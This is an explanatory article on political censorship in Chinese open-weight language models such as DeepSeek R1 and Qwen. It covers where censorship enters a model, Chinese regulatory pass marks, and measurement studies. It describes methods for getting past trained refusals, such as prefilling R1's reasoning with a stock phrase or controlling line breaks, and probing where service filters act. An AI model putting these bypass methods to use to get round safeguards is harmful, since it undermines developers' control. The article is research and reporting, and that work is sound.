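# Political censorship in Chinese open-weight AI models and efforts to remove it

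## Open weights and the Chinese rules on what a model may say

Chinese companies publish some of the world's most widely used AI language models. The start-up DeepSeek and the internet group Alibaba, which calls its models Qwen, release many of theirs with open weights, meaning that anyone with enough hardware can download the trained numbers that make up a model, run it and change it. Many of these models refuse questions that are sensitive for the Chinese state, such as those about the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or answer them with the government's official line. Some do so even on computers the developer doesn't control. Since early 2025, researchers, companies and hobbyists have measured this behaviour, looked for which parts of the network produce it and tried to remove it. Their results bear on how much authority a developer, or a state acting through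 a developer, keeps over an open-weight model after its release.

### What travels with the weights

In January 2025 the DeepSeek app was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. It ran R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Meyer reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (2025) that when users asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out an account of the massacre, then deleted it and displayed a stock reply: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When users asked about the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, the app wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations, then replaced them with the same reply.

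When R1 runs locally, from downloaded weights on hardware that DeepSeek does not control, its answers are no longer deleted, but it still responds to many political questions with a refusal or a stock official answer. So in January 2025, a program around R1 was removing text that the model had written, and the model had also learned not to write some politically sensitive text.

Early reports often blurred this, partly because the full R1 is too large for a laptop. Meyer's local test used an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It declined to answer only when Meyer asked whether Xi Jinping had done any bad things, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Someone who tried "DeepSeek" on a laptop that week could honestly give the opposite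 account from someone who tried it on a phone.

Censorship can enter a model, or the service around it, at four places. The first is the very large collection of text from which the model learns to predict text. If that collection leaves out an event, or describes it mostly in the words of state media, the model may never learn the facts or may repeat the official version as the standard account. The second is post-training, which teaches the model how to answer and what to decline. Here a developer can reward refusals on chosen topics, or reward a particular account of them. The other two apply when a company hosts the model through its own app, website or programming interface. The company can put a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) ahead of every question, and it can add filters, which are separate programs that read the question or the answer and can block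 it.

Training text and post-training both change the weights, so their effects remain in any downloaded copy of the model. The system prompt and the filters are on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the model gets neither, and writes their own system prompt or uses none.

It is often hard to tell from outside a hosted service which of these mechanisms is at work. The press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders put over 100 prompts on around 30 topics to DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie. One case in its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, is plainly a filter. DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates, and the whole list vanished once the letters "Liu" appeared, the start of the name of the imprisoned Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo. The cause is less clear for Qwen's reply about the Xinjiang camps, which called reports of concentration camps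 "baseless speculation" and described vocational training centres instead. That reply could come from the training text, post-training or a hidden instruction, and finding out which requires running the weights or watching the traffic, not just questioning the website.

### Filters around the hosted services

A chatbot's server sends its answer to the browser in small pieces, which the browser displays as they arrive. If a filter stops an answer half-way, the first part has already reached the user's machine, even if the page then removes it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues used this leak to work out where five services block content in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the network security conference NDSS 2026. The services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok), Kimi (from the start-up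 Moonshot AI) and Qwen.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They put each version to each service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. A script typed each question into a new chat at human speed, while the researchers decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the server and compared what the server sent with what the page displayed. Qwen's server answered "Who is the leader of China?" with a complete, unremarkable response naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed a content security warning.

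The traffic revealed blocking at three stages:

- At the input, a filter reads the question and stops it before the model writes anything. DeepSeek's server then returns an error that mentions a content filter, and Qwen's an error with the label "input".
- After a web search, the service halts before the answer begins. By then the links it found have already gone to the user's machine.
- At the output, a filter reads the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off, or the page hides it. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent a full answer of which the page displayed a word or two.

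Input filters were almost perfectly consistent. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input once, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese, and a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June. Output filters were inconsistent. Of the 349 question versions that triggered an output filter at least once, only 29 did so in every run. This is expected because a model words its answer differently on each run and the filter reacts to the wording.

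Over the whole test, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 question versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These counts are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to trigger blocking and counted only overt blocks, not what the models themselves had learned to decline or distort. Doubao's low count may mean that it is laxer, or that its underlying model already gave safe answers, leaving little for the filter to block.

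Cut-off answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the model had usually written most of a reply before the filter acted. In those cases post-training had not stopped the model from answering, although the reply may still have followed the official line. DeepSeek's service let through 88.3% of its answers when it did not search the web and only 22.4% when it did. Search results may add sensitive names to an answer, or the service may have searched mainly on the more sensitive questions.

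Users abroad met the same filters. In February 2025, before the main test, the team tried the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same software and equally consistent input blocking. Ablove and colleagues note that the open versions of these models lack the filters. All the censorship they counted is therefore absent from downloaded copies.

### How a legal duty becomes a training target

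Chinese regulation has, in steps, made it necessary for companies with filters like these to censor the model as well.

The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official statement of national virtues. It bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, among other things. The ban on harming the nation's image is broad, and the article makes no exception for true statements. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop and remove it, correct the fault by measures such as "model optimization training", and report it to the authorities.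 Such training changes the model's weights, so compliance can involve more than filtering output. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people.

Engineers get their numerical targets from TC260, a committee for cybersecurity standards, rather than from these rules. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), catalogued as TC260-003, sets out what a company has to show in the assessment it submits when it files. The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the socialist core values, and these repeat much of Article 4, including harming the image of the state. The company builds three banks of test questions and measures how its model does on a random sample from each.

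| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The document defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The weights themselves therefore have to meet the 90% mark, and a company cannot reach it by filtering the output.

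The third bank must include questions on China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined everything about Chinese politics would fail. The model has to answer such questions without harming the image of the state or touching any of the other listed risks. Although TC260 does not say so, the easiest way to do this is to give the government's own account. A model trained to these thresholds would be likely to mix flat refusals with official-line answers, as R1 does.

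The rules also cover training text. Before collecting from a source, a company must sample it, and may not use it if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information". The company must then check 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished collection by hand, and at least 96% must pass. It may not include any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. It is doubtful that companies follow these rules thoroughly, since DeepSeek's model could hardly have written the paragraphs that its app deleted if its training text had contained no forbidden material.

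Companies write their own test questions and may run the assessment themselves, with senior managers signing the report. All companies must meet the same thresholds, but each has to guess what an official would object to, so a more cautious company can train its model to follow stricter limits than others do.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are among the organisations that drafted it. It keeps the 90% requirement for raw output in its main text and moves the question banks and refusal rates, with the same figures, into an appendix headed "for Reference". It is more explicit about training than its predecessor. It requires output safety to be one of the main measures of quality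 during training, and suggests building a bank of questions that draw risky answers from the model, using them to optimise the model, and then testing it again. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that its stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese firms compete so hard and update their models so fast.

R1 appeared in January 2025, when only the 2024 document was in place. The two documents show that a company in DeepSeek's position had a numerical reason to put the censorship into the weights, but they are not evidence of what DeepSeek did in training.

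### What the rules leave open about publishing weights

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Publishing a model's weights for anyone in the world to download fits neither description well. DeepSeek serves the mainland public through its app, but a programmer in Berlin who runs R1 on a rented machine is not using that service.

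Neither the Measures nor the two standards have a provision specifically about publishing weights. They do not clearly require a company to censor the model it releases to foreigners, but they do not prevent it from doing so. A company may release abroad the same model it trained to pass at home. This is probably the cheapest option, since a separate export version would need its own post-training and testing, and Chinese users could download that version too. If so, foreign users get Chinese political censorship as a by-product of domestic compliance, without anyone having decided to export it. The rules contain no evidence that an official made such a decision, though evidence from elsewhere would change this conclusion.

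Two clauses come close to addressing open weights. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, a company that builds a public service on someone else's model must use one that the authorities have on file. This gives a developer that wants Chinese businesses to build on its weights a further reason to make the weights themselves comply. The 2025 national standard has a section on models that run on a user's device, which requires the provider to install a security module that checks the output against keyword lists, keeps logs and fetches new lists whenever the device goes online. The drafters evidently saw that filters on a server don't cover a model running on a phone. However, the requirement applies only to providers that deliver a packaged service, and doesn't cover bare weights that someone obtains and runs independently of the developer.

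### Whether Beijing will restrict open releases

The government could also stop companies from publishing the weights in the first place. Chinese legal scholars have discussed this idea at length, and Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see official thinking converging on a graded system. They describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, made in May 2026 at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. General-purpose models would need only a filing. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not release the weights of any model that touches the core of national security. By late July, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the same reasoning to the general public.

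According to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China's Commerce Ministry had by then called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss options for curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, including a ban on public release.

Still, there are solid reasons to keep releasing models openly. Cheung and Wang point out that open weights let Chinese banks, ministries and the army run models offline on secret data, with no supplier able to cut them off. Open weights also let China, which is short of advanced chips, draw on the work of developers everywhere, and they give domestic chipmakers a model to tune their hardware for.

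Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Some observers thought Xi Jinping had settled the matter in a July 2026 speech that called for open source and openness, but Webster notes that Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster expects limits only if officials see a risk that outweighs the commercial and diplomatic gains and that they cannot reduce in some other way.

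Cyberattacks could become such a risk, in Webster's view, if a freely available Chinese model helped someone damage Chinese systems or caused a disaster abroad for which the world blamed China. A model that helped to design a pathogen could be another, though officials might prefer to have developers remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data or teach the model to refuse. He also thinks Beijing can wait, because Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six months and new dangers will probably appear in the United States first. Companies may also close their models for their own reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its programming interface, probably to earn money from it, but published weights again with Qwen 3.8.

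In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but not access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Comments closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that within a week a CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing.

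This looks much closer to Chen's middle tier than to a ban, and it partly supports both readings, since grading has started but openness remains the default. The draft also means that Chinese law now addresses sending models abroad. But it treats the weights as a technology with security uses. The ministry mentioned malicious software and threats to critical infrastructure, and the reported terms include no test of an exported model's output on Tiananmen or Taiwan.

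Webster ranks political dissent low among the likely triggers, although it is the danger foreign commentators most often expect to alarm the Party. Anyone in China who wanted to reach a large audience using an uncensored model would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and the strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He adds that Chinese models carry "some degree of political discipline" in their weights at release. This last reassurance is weaker than the others because it holds only as long as people who download the weights cannot train or edit the discipline out.

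## What DeepSeek R1 censors when run locally

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, May 2025) is the most detailed measurement of political censorship in DeepSeek's weights. It collected 10,030 English questions about China that R1 refused or answered with official slogans, but that three American models did not refuse. Its figures describe the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025, and later DeepSeek models may behave differently.

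### Telling political censorship from ordinary caution

Nearly every chat model declines some requests, so Naseh and colleagues compare R1 with a group of reference models. When all the models decline, as they do when asked for help making a bomb or breaking into a network, the researchers call it "global censorship". They use "local censorship" for cases where R1 withholds or distorts an answer that the reference models give. "Model-specific censorship" would be a clearer name, since "local" here does not refer to where the model runs.

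In late January 2025, Ian Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* described a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes software for probing language models. Promptfoo started with hand-written questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, and used a model to expand them to 1,360 prompts. R1 censored 1,156 of these, or about 85%.

Naseh and colleagues tested the 1,156 prompts censored by DeepSeek R1 on o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It censored about 83% of them too, which leaves roughly 200 that show anything peculiar to R1. Many of the prompts ask for help that a cautious model from any country might decline, such as how to get around local media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei.

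R1's reply can be propaganda even when a reference model also flags the prompt. It answered the Taipei request with a paragraph claiming that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, rather than a standard safety refusal. *R1dacted* drops every prompt that a reference model flags, so it also excludes some propaganda. The remaining cases are cleaner evidence of censorship, but they undercount it.

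Naseh and colleagues define model-specific censorship as following the policies or intentions of the model's owner, but comparing outputs cannot establish an intention. It can show that R1 behaves differently from the models it is compared with. Those were all American, so the data would have missed any subject that American companies also avoid. This hardly matters for Tiananmen or Taiwan, because any encyclopaedia has the facts that R1 leaves out.

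### From deleted articles to 10,030 questions

Naseh and colleagues identified sensitive subjects using material that Chinese censors had deleted. China Digital Times, an independent bilingual news organisation, archives articles that have disappeared from the Chinese internet. The researchers drew up a long list of keywords from 1,965 of these articles and their human-assigned subject labels. They then used ChatGPT to help reduce the list to 96 categories and subcategories, which include named people, historical events and broader themes.

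GPT-4o then wrote 1,164 questions: ten for each person, 14 for each event and 20 for each remaining category. The other questions came from real people. The researchers searched two public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each with about 85 million entries, for posts of moderate length containing one of their keywords. They had GPT-4o keep only clearly worded English questions about China, and they removed duplicates.

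The researchers then dropped any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, flagged as unsafe or harmful. They asked R1 the rest and kept only those it censored. The 10,030 remaining questions deal most often with China's international affairs, and many others concern Taiwan or the Communist Party. Tiananmen is the most common event and Xi Jinping the most common person.

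Because that last step excluded every question R1 answered, the collection cannot show how often R1 censors. *R1dacted* gives an English censorship rate of 100%, but this is a result of the exclusion. Naseh and colleagues also do not report how many Twitter and Reddit questions they put to R1, so readers cannot calculate what share it answered.

GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and about 1,030 of them are in the final set, where they make up 10.3% of the total. R1 therefore censored roughly 89% of GPT-4o's questions, or more if the reference models had already removed some.

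### Mostly slogans, rarely refusals

R1 normally writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers. When it censors a question, it usually leaves nothing between the markers. It then either refuses with a short apology or repeats the Chinese government's line in a stock paragraph. When asked for the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 gave no history of the movement and answered that Taiwan had always been Chinese, that Beijing opposed separatism and that reunification would surely come.

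| Source of the questions | Share of the set | Official-line answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 45.1% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Twitter | 44.6% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3% | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| All | 100% | 97.3% | 2.7% |

A test that searched R1's output for apologies would have missed nearly all of this. The proportions also matter to users, because people who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, while someone who knows little about Taiwan may mistake the stock paragraph for an answer.

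Researchers can easily identify censored answers by their missing reasoning. DeepSeek warns in the notes accompanying the weights that R1 models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries", but does not say which. Ian Webster's count of 1,156 relied on missing reasoning alone.

Empty reasoning is a good but imperfect marker of censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 300 replies, half of them refusals, from a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Empty reasoning accompanied 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included short, harmless answers and longer ones that followed the official line. Naseh and colleagues would count the longer ones as censored, so the 60% figure understates how well empty reasoning identifies censorship. Still,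 a count based only on empty reasoning may include some uncensored replies.

*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) tested three smaller distilled models on 1,455 prompts about subjects that the Chinese authorities would probably object to, 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of the political prompts, at most about 5% of the harmful requests and no more than 3% of the harmless ones. They usually reasoned before declining a harmful request. This looks more like a separately trained response to political subjects than a side effect of general caution.

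Small formatting details can switch the response on or off. Cyberey and Evans explain that a distilled model goes on to reason if it writes a single line break after the opening marker, but stops if it writes a double break. DeepSeek recommends that users insert the single break themselves to make sure the model reasons. Two people running identical weights could therefore see quite different amounts of censorship, depending on whether their software follows this advice. This difference may be one reason why Naseh and colleagues, using other prompts, found almost no censorship in the same distilled models.

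Naseh and colleagues also tried starting R1's reasoning for it by inserting "Okay, the user is asking", a phrase with which R1 often begins on ordinary questions. They repeated the phrase if R1 still wrote no reasoning. R1 then produced both reasoning and a full answer for 97.86% of the 10,030 questions. It refused 13 outright, and in 202 cases it reasoned at length but still ended with a refusal or a stock reply. The full answers were not necessarily accurate, but they show that R1 usually fails to answer these questions because of how it begins its reply, not simply because it lacks the information.

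In the reverse experiment, Rager and colleagues forced the 70-billion-parameter model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions. It refused three, including one about kinds of tea and where they come from. Empty reasoning alone therefore rarely causes a refusal, at least in that model. A sensitive question seems to trigger both the empty reasoning and the refusal.

### How often an ordinary question fails

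For a fairer estimate of how often R1 censors, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, phrased as an ordinary user might ask them, and this time didn't select for censorship. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in another 20. Even if it answered every question in the remaining ten, it censored at least 88% of the 2,880 questions, close to the estimate from GPT-4o's earlier batch.

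R1 censored a somewhat smaller share of questions about the Dalai Lama (77%), about smog and the case of Lei Yang, who died in police custody in Beijing (73%), and about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign (67%). The Party has admitted errors in the Great Leap Forward, which may be why R1 censored that topic less, though Naseh and colleagues offer no explanation.

A category with 30 censored replies out of 30 could still have a true censorship rate as low as about 90%, so the 66 categories do not prove a total ban on 66 subjects. Naseh and colleagues do not report checking the new questions against the reference models, which may have declined a few of them. All the categories come from articles that censors had deleted. R1 almost always censors direct questions on those subjects, but the test did not measure how it responds on other subjects, such as Chinese cooking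 or railways.

The researchers next had GPT-4o translate the 10,030 English questions and GPT-4.1 judge R1's replies. R1 censored 99.57% of the questions in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The researchers suggest the differences reflect how much attention each language received in training.

The English questions were chosen because R1 had already censored them once, so the results don't show that R1 is strictest in English. Its wording varies from run to run, and it would probably have answered a few of them on a second try. Comparing the three translated versions with one another avoids this problem and shows that R1 censors less in languages further from Chinese and English. It still censors most of the questions in Farsi, a language that matters little to a Chinese company's domestic compliance.

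GPT-4.1 had instructions to count as censored only refusals and slogan-like replies that failed to answer the question. Partial answers and factual errors counted as uncensored, so the rates leave out any subtler distortion.

R1 would summarise and translate texts on sensitive subjects, even though it would not answer one-line questions about the same subjects. Naseh and colleagues tested it on the 1,965 articles that Beijing had removed from the internet, which GPT-4o had first translated into English, and on 55 Wikipedia pages about sensitive subjects. They saw no evidence of censorship in either the summaries or the translations.

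A company that uses R1 to summarise foreign news may never notice the censorship, while a student who asks it about Chinese history will run into it immediately. But Naseh and colleagues do not explain how they judged the summaries. If they only checked for refusals and slogans, they would have missed a summary that left out an awkward fact. The articles were also in English, so the result may not hold for Chinese text.

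### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Some censorship may change only R1's answer and leave its reasoning intact. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, using 646 topics from the same China Digital Times archive. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They then divided the number of topic words in the answer by the number in the reasoning. A score of zero means R1 used topic words in its reasoning but none in its answer.

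The audit used DeepSeek's own API, so the company's filters could have affected the results. For twelve topics (1.9%), the API returned neither reasoning nor an answer. It gave the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank response for the other eight. The errors clearly came from the service, and the blanks may have too, so these twelve cases don't show how the downloaded weights would respond.

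A further 72 topics (11.1%) scored zero. These were most common in law, politics and history, and specific events scored zero more often than general themes. None of the 20 comparison topics, which were unrelated to China, scored zero. That difference could be due to chance, because a group of 20 topics with an 11% rate would have no zeros about one time in ten. Across all the scores, though, R1 kept significantly fewer topic words on the Chinese topics than on the comparison topics.

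The method behind the 11.1% figure detects when R1 changes the subject, but the figure is not a rate of censorship. An answer that discusses a subject in other words can score zero, and an answer that repeats the official line on Taiwan will score well because it mentions Taiwan. Most of the stock paragraphs in *R1dacted* would also pass.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have said without interference by giving its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and having V3 write the reply. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "people" appeared in V3's replies but were often missing from R1's, so the researchers infer that these words were suppressed.

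This is much less convincing. R1 writes its reasoning and its answer in one continuous run, with no other model in between. V3 is also not a neutral standard, since it censored about 13% of the questions in *R1dacted*. V3 received the reasoning without the original request, so it may have mistaken the reasoning for a draft to assess. The most frequent "missing" words are consistent with that, as they include "review", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve".

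Puzzlingly, R1's reasoning in the audit mentioned every topic except in the twelve failures, whereas in *R1dacted* R1 typically didn't reason at all about the questions it censored. Qiu and colleagues attribute their lower rate of outright blocking to the choice of model, saying that Naseh and colleagues tested distilled versions. But this misreads *R1dacted*, whose main results are for the full R1.

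Three other explanations for the gap are more likely. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that had already triggered censorship. A request to comment on a topic is also less pointed than a direct question, and DeepSeek's own service may insert the line break that makes R1 reason. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

### Qwen 2 came before R1

Naseh and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, R1 was the first model with this kind of censorship in its weights, where it persists on a private machine. But at least one earlier model had it too. In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Leonard Lin (2024) found it in an Alibaba model running locally. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, wrote about Lin's results on 9 June 2024, seven months before R1 appeared.

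Lin wanted to know whether Qwen2-7B-Instruct would make a good starting point for further training. Lin tested questions by hand, with suggestions from ChatGPT and Claude, and collected about 95 that the model reliably refused. They covered Tiananmen and lesser-known protests, the Uyghurs, civil rights and ways around China's internet blocks. Lin published the questions, and the code repository *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship* links to them. Naseh and colleagues report finding only one relevant set of prompts, so they evidently missed Lin's.

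Qwen 2 also gave answers that followed the Chinese government's line, and small changes in wording could trigger them. It answered that Taiwan had never been a country when asked about the island's political status, but described it as self-governing since 1949 when asked simply to talk about Taiwan. Asked three times what was happening to the Uyghurs, it gave two versions of the government's account and refused once.

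When Lin asked the model the refused questions in Chinese, refusals fell by more than 80%. Some of that drop is a selection effect, as with R1's English rate, because Lin had picked questions that failed in English. The model could also censor a topic without refusing to answer. It always declined to discuss the Xinjiang detention camps in English, but in Chinese it called them a lie spread by people with bad intentions.

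Lin also asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. The model refused to answer in English, and in Chinese it produced a story about a woman in the 1930s who escapes an arranged marriage. Lin used Claude to translate and check the reply, and Claude's output described it as a clear example of altered or censored knowledge. Language models also invent answers when they lack the relevant information, so this case alone cannot show whether the story resulted from censorship or a gap in the model's knowledge.

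A test that Lin's repository dates to March 2024 had already shown signs of such censorship. In *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nancy Yu compared Chinese models on their official sites with versions on Hugging Face, a foreign model-sharing platform where the Chinese keyword filters do not apply. An earlier DeepSeek model took the Party's side in both places. Yi, a model from another Chinese company, appeared uncensored on Hugging Face, so even then Chinese developers differed in how much political control they put into the models they released.

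## How censorship differs between models, languages and generations

Comparisons since Yu's early test cover many more models. On average, Chinese models withhold or distort more information about Chinese politics than foreign models do. But any particular answer depends heavily on the model, its version and the language of the question.

### Chinese and American models on the same questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) tested nine models with 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu took the subjects from events China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. They classed 30 of the questions as less sensitive after checking that a Chinese search engine returned information on the subjects.

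Four of the models were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The other five were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. All but DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2023, so most of the results for Chinese models are from the first wave of Chinese chatbots. Nearly every model was asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when they didn't refuse.

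The evidence on errors is more mixed. Pan and Xu counted an answer as wrong only if it missed the key facts completely. By this measure, DeepSeek was wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models, although BaiChuan declined so many questions that it had fewer chances to get one wrong. In one error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

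Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than regulation. A model that learns from censored Chinese text may lack some facts. If that were the main cause, models should fail far more often on questions in Chinese than on the same questions in English. They did fail more often in Chinese, but the gap between the two languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers might also explain the results, but then the Chinese models should have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions too. Most of the gap in refusals disappeared on those questions.

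The comparison between languages is not decisive, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its answers in English. Pan and Xu warn that they compared existing models at particular moments and did not prove that regulation caused the difference. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, which fits a regulatory explanation. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the result. The text of the rules is stronger evidence that regulation is the cause, because it sets companies pass marks for this kind of refusal.

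Pan and Xu obtained these figures through programming interfaces, not from models run locally, so a company's filters may have caused some of the refusals. They identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable" in short replies, so they did not count a fluent paragraph repeating the official line as a refusal.

### Four kinds of answer

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had people read the answers instead. The paper is mostly about what happens inside the networks, but it also compares the answers of small open-weight models. In the Chinese-language test, two people labelled four models' answers to 16 prompts, one accusatory and one provocative for each of eight subjects.

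| Model | Developer | Official line | Accurate | Evasive | Refusal | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| R1, distilled 7B version | DeepSeek | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

An answer could get several labels, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

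The percentages come from 32 answers per model, but these appear to be 16 prompts answered twice, once normally and once, as a control, after an unrelated edit to the network. Frank reports the same share of official-line answers in both conditions. The real sample is therefore 16 questions per model, enough to show that Qwen and GLM differ but not that Qwen is worse than DeepSeek.

Zhipu's model was accurate far more often than Microsoft's Phi, which avoided the question 59% of the time. That figure is the least reliable in the table because the two readers often disagreed about which answers were evasive.

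Censorship can differ widely between models from the same company. Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B has the same architecture as its GLM-4-9B but had further training in reasoning. Frank had Google's Gemini score the models' Chinese-language answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official line). GLM-4 averaged 1.08 and GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75. The scores are rough, but a gap that wide between two such similar models suggests that post-training matters more than which company made the model.

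Results for later GLM models are also mixed. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) tested a GLM model that the French company Mistral offers to its customers and found that it gave propaganda or refused 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. But when another tester asked the small GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it began its answer with "Yes" and listed the main areas in which the UN and others have documented violations.

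### What happened when eight prompts became 32

Small tests can also show differences between models that don't exist. Frank screened 46 models from 28 developers by comparing prompts about China with matched prompts about other countries. For example, the Tiananmen prompts were matched with prompts about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. A model that censored the China prompts more often than the matched prompts was singling out China.

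With eight prompts of each kind, many models seemed to do this. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a gap of 88 percentage points, a version of DeepSeek V3 had 75 and MiniMax had 61. When Frank used 32 prompts, the gaps shrank to 9, −3 and 0. Eight models returned too many errors to use. Among the other 38 models, 29 had gaps of ten points or less in either direction.

Four models still had gaps above 20 points: Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (74 points each), Amazon's Nova (38) and a model from the Chinese company Meituan (21). Ernie's gap had seemed to run in the opposite direction in the first screen, at −50.

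Frank blames the small sample, since one changed answer in eight moves the result by 12.5 points. That can't fully explain Kimi K2, whose gap fell from 88 points on eight prompts, a difference of seven answers, to nine points on 32 prompts, a difference of three. If the 32 prompts included the first eight, something else must have changed between the two runs, such as the model's answers or Frank's scoring.

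The 29 neutral results are weak evidence that those models are free of censorship, because the 32 prompts were in English, the language in which most of these models censor less. It is also unclear how the screen relates to Frank's other tests. Qwen3-8B had a 74-point gap in the screen but refused only 12.5% of the English prompts when Frank tested its weights, so either the screen counted more than refusals or the model ran under different conditions.

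### Refusals disappear and the official line remains

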